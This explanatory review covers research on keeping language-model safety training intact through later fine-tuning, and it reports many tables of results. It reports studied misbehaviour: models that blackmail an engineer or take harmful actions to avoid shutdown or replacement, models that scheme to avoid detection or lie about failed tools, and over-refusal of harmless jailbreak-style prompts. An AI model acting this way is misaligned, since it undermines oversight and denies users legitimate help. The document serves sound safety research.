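$$\hat F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\, g_i^\top, \qquad g_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

where $y_i$ is a refusal of the harmful request $x_i$ and $\pi_\theta$ gives the model's probability for it. The largest eigenvalue of this matrix measures sensitivity to weight changes in the most sensitive direction. After the 100 examples, it rose 11.2-fold in part of the last layer. The same measure for answers to science questions rose only 1.2-fold.

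The growth in the eigenvalue may be a result of the lost refusals and not their cause. When a model gives refusals a lower probability, the gradient on refusal text grows, and so does the eigenvalue. The researchers also patched activations between the safe and the fine-tuned model and found the strongest effect in the final layer. But patching the final layer's output is bound to have a strong effect, because the scores for the next token depend only on that output.

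### Larger safety sets last longer

Hsiung and colleagues safety-trained the base model Llama-2-7B themselves so they could control the original safety data. They mixed 52,000 general conversations with up to 7,700 harmful requests and safe answers. For the smaller safety sets, they chose the examples whose activations were most similar to those of the later fine-tuning data, the least similar examples, or a random selection. That fine-tuning data was either Alpaca or SAMSum, a set of 16,000 messenger conversations with summaries.

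The table gives the share of harmful test requests that received an unsafe answer. For the last two columns, the researchers also mixed safety examples into the later data, equal to 3% of that data's size.

| Original safety examples | Before later training | After Alpaca | After SAMSum | Alpaca plus 3% safety | SAMSum plus 3% safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 55.3% | 55.7% | 31.7% | 17.7% |
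| 1,000, most similar | 21.7% | 48.3% | 55.0% | 32.7% | 7.3% |
| 1,000, random | 21.7% | 56.3% | 48.7% | 30.7% | 6.3% |
| 1,000, least similar | 21.3% | 45.3% | 47.7% | 29.0% | 3.7% |
| 5,000, most similar | 7.0% | 44.7% | 39.0% | 27.7% | 4.3% |
| 5,000, random | 6.7% | 41.3% | 36.7% | 23.0% | 3.3% |
| 5,000, least similar | 6.7% | 39.7% | 35.7% | 17.3% | 2.0% |
| All 7,700 | 3.3% | 32.3% | 29.7% | 21.7% | 2.7% |

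The random selections come from the same pool, so differences in their results are evidence about the effect of size. Safety training on 1,000 random examples cut unsafe answers from 63% to 22%, but after training on Alpaca, the model did no better than one that had never had safety training. The model trained on the full safety set gave unsafe answers about a third of the time after Alpaca.

Similarity had a smaller effect. In these two tasks, the least similar examples lasted better than the most similar ones by 3 to 7 points, and the gap reached 10 points in a 13-billion-parameter model. But in one case the random selection did worst, though it should have fallen in between. When the later data was 100 harmful examples, the least similar 5,000 did slightly worse than the most similar 5,000. If each percentage comes from 300 requests, as the rounding suggests, its standard error is up to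 about 3 points, so a single gap of this size could be chance. A developer also has to know what the later data will be to use this method.

Adding safety examples to the later data helped much more. With Alpaca, a model trained without the original safety examples then did about as well as one trained with 1,000 of them. With SAMSum, the original examples still made a clear difference.

### Fixed refusals and answers grounded in the request

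The wording of the answers also affects how long safety training lasts. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* that stock refusals form an "outlier mode", a pattern of response to which the original model assigns low probability and which hardly depends on the request. In their test, half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to 1,000 harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information". For harmless requests, the most common opening appeared in about 1% of answers.

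To see how a model learns such a pattern, the researchers trained one on a mix of harmful and harmless requests. The answer to every harmful request was either the same refusal, the same fluent but unrelated sentence, or a safe answer written for that request. Within about 100 steps, the model reproduced either fixed sentence almost perfectly for both new harmful requests and those in the training data. It had learned a shortcut that worked across the dataset, and the sentence's meaning made little difference to how fast it learned. When the target answers were written for each request, the model's answers matched them much less closely, but this comparison is less informative because a model can't be expected to guess the exact wording of an answer it has never seen.

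The researchers then compared the gradients that different answers produce in the output layer of Llama-3-8B. They used the same four harmful requests and the same starting weights each time:

| Training answer | Loss | Gradient norm | Cosine similarity to the fixed refusal's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 6.74 | 58.6 | 1.00 |
| Arbitrary fixed sentence | 7.09 | 54.4 | 0.30 |
| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 4.30 | 26.2 | 0.23 |
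| Answer grounded in the request | 1.23 | 7.3 | −0.05 |

A fixed refusal therefore produces about as large a gradient in the output layer as an arbitrary sentence does, and one eight times as large as a grounded answer does. Much of this follows from how unexpected each answer is. A loss of 6.74 means the model gave the refusal's tokens a typical probability of about 1 in 850, compared with about 3 in 10 for the grounded answers. The gradients describe only the first update, so they can't show how long a behavior will last. They also don't separate the effect of grounding from that of length, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

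The main experiment tested retention by training three base models on 9,000 harmless instructions and 1,000 harmful ones, then, in a second stage, on 10,000 harmless instructions from Alpaca. The harmful requests were paired with fixed refusals, a chat model's ordinary answers, or grounded answers that explain what is wrong with the particular request and redirect the user. The first two columns of figures show how often each model gave harmful answers to a standard set of 520 requests. The last column shows the share of safe answers after the second stage divided by the share before it.

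| Model | Answers in safety training | Harmful before | Harmful after | Rise in points | Safe answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed refusals | 49.3% | 74.8% | 25.6 | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Chat model's answers | 46.5% | 63.8% | 17.3 | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Grounded answers | 28.8% | 58.7% | 29.9 | 58% |
| Mistral-7B | Fixed refusals | 23.9% | 86.5% | 62.6 | 18% |
| Mistral-7B | Chat model's answers | 18.3% | 73.2% | 54.9 | 33% |
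| Mistral-7B | Grounded answers | 10.5% | 70.1% | 59.6 | 33% |
| Llama-3-8B | Fixed refusals | 41.9% | 79.8% | 38.0 | 35% |
| Llama-3-8B | Chat model's answers | 37.7% | 68.7% | 31.0 | 50% |
| Llama-3-8B | Grounded answers | 35.1% | 60.6% | 25.5 | 61% |

Training on grounded answers left every model safer than training on fixed refusals did, both before and after the second stage. It is less clear that grounded answers slowed the loss of safety during that stage. Compared with fixed refusals, grounded answers led to a clearly smaller rise in the rate of harmful responses in Llama, a nearly equal rise in Mistral, and a larger rise in Qwen.

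A small rise in the harmful rate can mislead, though, because a model that is already unsafe has few safe answers left to lose. In a variant meant to make refusals last beyond the first few tokens, Llama's harmful rate rose by less than 5 points, but only because it started at 77%. The share of safe answers kept accounts for different starting rates, and by that measure grounded answers did better than fixed refusals in all three models. In Qwen, however, the chat model's ordinary answers did better still, so grounding can't be the whole explanation.

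The number of harmful requests was the same for every type of answer, so these results concern how uniform the answers were. Safety training on 1,000 examples did not last well with any type of answer, since at least 59% of the model's answers were harmful by the end.

Further tests mostly gave similar results. When Llama-3-8B was trained further on school mathematics instead of Alpaca, its refusal rate fell from 60.6% to 16.2% if its safety training had used fixed refusals, and from 67.7% to 34.2% if it had used grounded answers. Most of Cao and colleagues' models kept refusing after training on the same kind of problems. But those were finished chat models that had already had far more safety training, and they were trained on 1,600 problems instead of three passes over 7,473.

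Compared with fixed refusals, grounded answers led to fewer responses with usable harmful detail at the main threshold, but slightly more at a stricter one (5.2% against 4.0%). Kim and Kim's models, which had no later training, also complied slightly more often with harmful requests after learning reasons without a refusal sentence. The advantage in immediate safety may therefore depend on the data and the test.

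Zhang and colleagues also studied preference training. One Mistral chat model had a harmful rate of 0.1% after this training, but later training on Alpaca raised it to 75%. In another experiment, they chose the preferred answers from a pool of safe ones that the model had generated. When they chose the answers to which the original model assigned the highest probability, the harmful rate was 14.8% at first and 58.6% after Alpaca. With the least probable answers, it was 12.9% and 65.8%. A model's safety immediately after safety training is therefore a poor guide to how much of it will remain after further training.

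### Adding 50 to 1,000 safety examples

The most direct protection is to include safety examples whenever the model is fine-tuned. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues introduced this approach in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2024) and found that a small number of examples made models safer, while too many made them refuse harmless requests. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), Pham, Thalanki and colleagues used the same pool of 2,483 safety examples to study how many are needed and which work best.

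They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 Alpaca examples and added between 50 and 1,000 safety examples. One strategy chose them at random. Another used only refusals of harmful requests, spread evenly over categories of harm. These are the shares of adversarial requests that drew an unsafe answer:

| Safety examples added | Random choice | Refusals spread over categories |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 58% | About 58% |
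| 50 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Most of the benefit came from the first 250 examples. Careful selection helped most with 100 to 150 examples. At 150, it helped about as much as adding 50 random examples, and by 1,000 it made almost no difference. False refusals also became more common as the number of examples grew. The abstract reports a 41% reduction in harmfulness from 0.05% additional data, but the matching result used 100 examples, which is 0.5% of 20,000.

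Pham and colleagues found refusals more effective than three other kinds of safe answer, which seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' results. However, their sample refusal to a request about stealing from Starbucks is closer to a grounded answer than to a fixed apology, because it identifies the act as theft, explains why it is wrong and suggests legal alternatives. They also measured safety right after training, not after a further round of training.

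The main model appears to be the base version of Llama 2, in which case the examples taught it to be safe rather than preserving earlier safety training. The researchers also tested a base and a chat version of Llama 3. With 100 random safety examples, the chat version scored 0.83 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.80 for the base version. A few examples may be more effective when the model has already learned the behavior they show.

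Another way to choose examples is by difficulty. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) sampled 64 answers from a model to each of 5,000 jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, for instance as role play. They kept the prompts that drew both harmful and safe answers, then trained the model on its own safe answers to the half that drew harmful answers most often, about 1,200 prompts.

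For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the success rate of new jailbreaks fell from 11.5% to 2.1%. But the model also refused 80 to 84% of harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, up from 20 to 22%, and 32% of plain harmless ones, up from 4.5%. It had evidently learned to treat that style as a reason to refuse. Adding an equal number of harmless prompts in that style, with helpful answers, reduced refusals to 49 to 51% for harmless jailbreak-style prompts and 14% for plain ones, while jailbreaks succeeded 5.1% of the time.

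These contrasting examples repaired only part of the damage. Training on a random half of the jailbreaks, mixed with the same harmless prompts, led to more successful jailbreaks (7.9%) but fewer false refusals on prompts in that style (30 to 40%). The hardest examples may therefore just make the model more cautious, rather than being better in general.

Gupta and colleagues also trained the same model only on its own answers to ordinary requests. Jailbreak success rose 1.3 points on the main test and 5.7 points on a set of plainly harmful requests. These increases are much smaller than the typical effect of training on Alpaca in Cao and colleagues' experiments, although the tests differ. The result fits the earlier finding that models usually forget less when they learn from their own outputs.

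### Failures of a new kind

New jailbreaks from the same collection are an easy test of transfer. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models, which flag conversations as safe or unsafe, on kinds of failure excluded from their training data. The models were trained on 85,164 labeled conversations. Because that dataset is large, the study is evidence about variety in training data rather than small size. The evidence is also indirect, since guard models judge answers rather than write them.

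The researchers set each guard model's threshold so that it flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. At that setting, a model with 9 billion parameters caught 90.8% of familiar unsafe conversations but far fewer of most new kinds:

| New kind of failure | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% |
| Scheming to avoid detection | 37.1% |
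| Hiding the use of a tool | 2.8% |
| Lying about a missing or failed tool | 0.6% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% |

The average over these seven is 31%. The paper's headline figure of 38.8% also counts the familiar cases.

To test whether more varied training data would help guard models catch new kinds of failure, Feng and colleagues trained seven models, each on the original data plus one new kind. For each kind, they counted the conversations caught by at least one of the six models that hadn't trained on it, and compared this with the number caught by a single model trained on the other six kinds together. Both approaches benefit when two kinds of failure are alike, so an advantage for the single model would come from learning the kinds in combination. The single model did much better on hidden tool use and scheming, but about the same on most of the others. Nothing in the training data showed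 in advance which kinds would benefit.

The researchers obtained a more consistent, though modest, gain by also flagging conversations whose activations were unlike the training data. This caught more unsafe cases, but it also flagged 98% of harmless conversations in Swahili. Adding 20 harmless Swahili examples reduced that to 7.6%, so a handful of examples can fix a gap once developers have found it.

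### Teaching reasons or teaching examples

If developers can't list every case, they might teach a model why some behavior is right and hope it applies the reason to other cases. Anthropic tested this in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The tests placed its model Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations with a strong incentive to do wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The model acted wrongly 22% of the time.

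The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it resisted similar temptations, but the rate at which it gave in fell only to 15%. They then produced new transcripts with the same good behavior but more open discussion of ethics and values in the visible answer, not in hidden reasoning. Training on these lowered the rate to about 3%.

A third dataset was much less like the test. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice guided by Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. Training on only 3 million tokens of this data matched the results of training on 85 million tokens of temptation transcripts, and the model also did better on a broader assessment of its behavior. During data preparation, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step,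 the trained model misbehaved in 19% of tests instead of about 1%.

Training on answers that give reasons worked better in these comparisons, but they don't isolate the effect of the reasons. The rewriting may have improved the answers in other ways, and an answer with reasons is still an example of good behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5 provides clearer evidence of the risk of narrow examples. Anthropic trained it on situations resembling the blackmail test, and it almost never resorted to blackmail in that test. In situations far from that data, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model trained with the newer methods.

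Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories of well-behaved AI systems, which reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning, but that stage also rewarded harmless behavior, so the result doesn't show whether the benefit would survive training that encourages harmful behavior.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a base model on documents that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences. One copy's documents attributed them to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations, with statements such as "I prefer cream cheese over Brie". Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American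 positions on politics. The conversations were very narrow and fitted either value equally well, so the earlier documents must have determined how each copy generalized from them.

The method also worked for safety. The researchers wrote documents explaining why a model should accept being replaced, trained models on them, and then fine-tuned on short conversations. Before this training, two Qwen models with 32 billion parameters took harmful actions to avoid replacement in 68% and 54% of tests. Afterward, the rates were 5% and 7%. Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning but no documents gave rates of 48% and 14%. The documents helped less as the fine-tuning data grew. With up to 80,000 conversations that included reasoning, one of the models came close to zero misbehavior with or without the documents.

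Li and colleagues compared documents based on five bare rules with versions that either explained the rules or divided them into many more specific ones. Models generalized better from both versions than from the bare rules, but explanations were more effective at stopping a model from twisting a rule to justify harm. One Qwen model did this in 20% of cases with bare rules, 12% with more specific rules and 2% with explanations. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* notes that the study covered only one form of misbehavior and did not test the method under reinforcement learning.

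### What a few hundred examples can do

A developer who mixes 250 to 500 safety examples into an ordinary fine-tuning run can expect far fewer harmful answers to requests of roughly the same kinds. The drop will probably be larger if the model has already had safety training. The examples should cover many categories of harm, and each answer should address the particular request. The developer should also include harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, then check for false refusals, which may remain common.

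The developer can't expect the effect to survive later training. Even 1,000 examples gave little lasting protection in models that had no other safety training, and the developer can't control what others do with a model after its release. In its own pipeline, the practical answer is to keep the safety examples, add them to every later training run and retest the model each time.

Training on a few hundred refusals also cannot prepare a model for failures of a different kind, such as lying about a tool that did not work. Teaching the model reasons for good behavior is the most promising approach to such cases, but the successful experiments used far more material. Li and colleagues' smallest fine-tuning set had 1,250 conversations, and they used it after training the model on 41 million tokens of explanatory documents.
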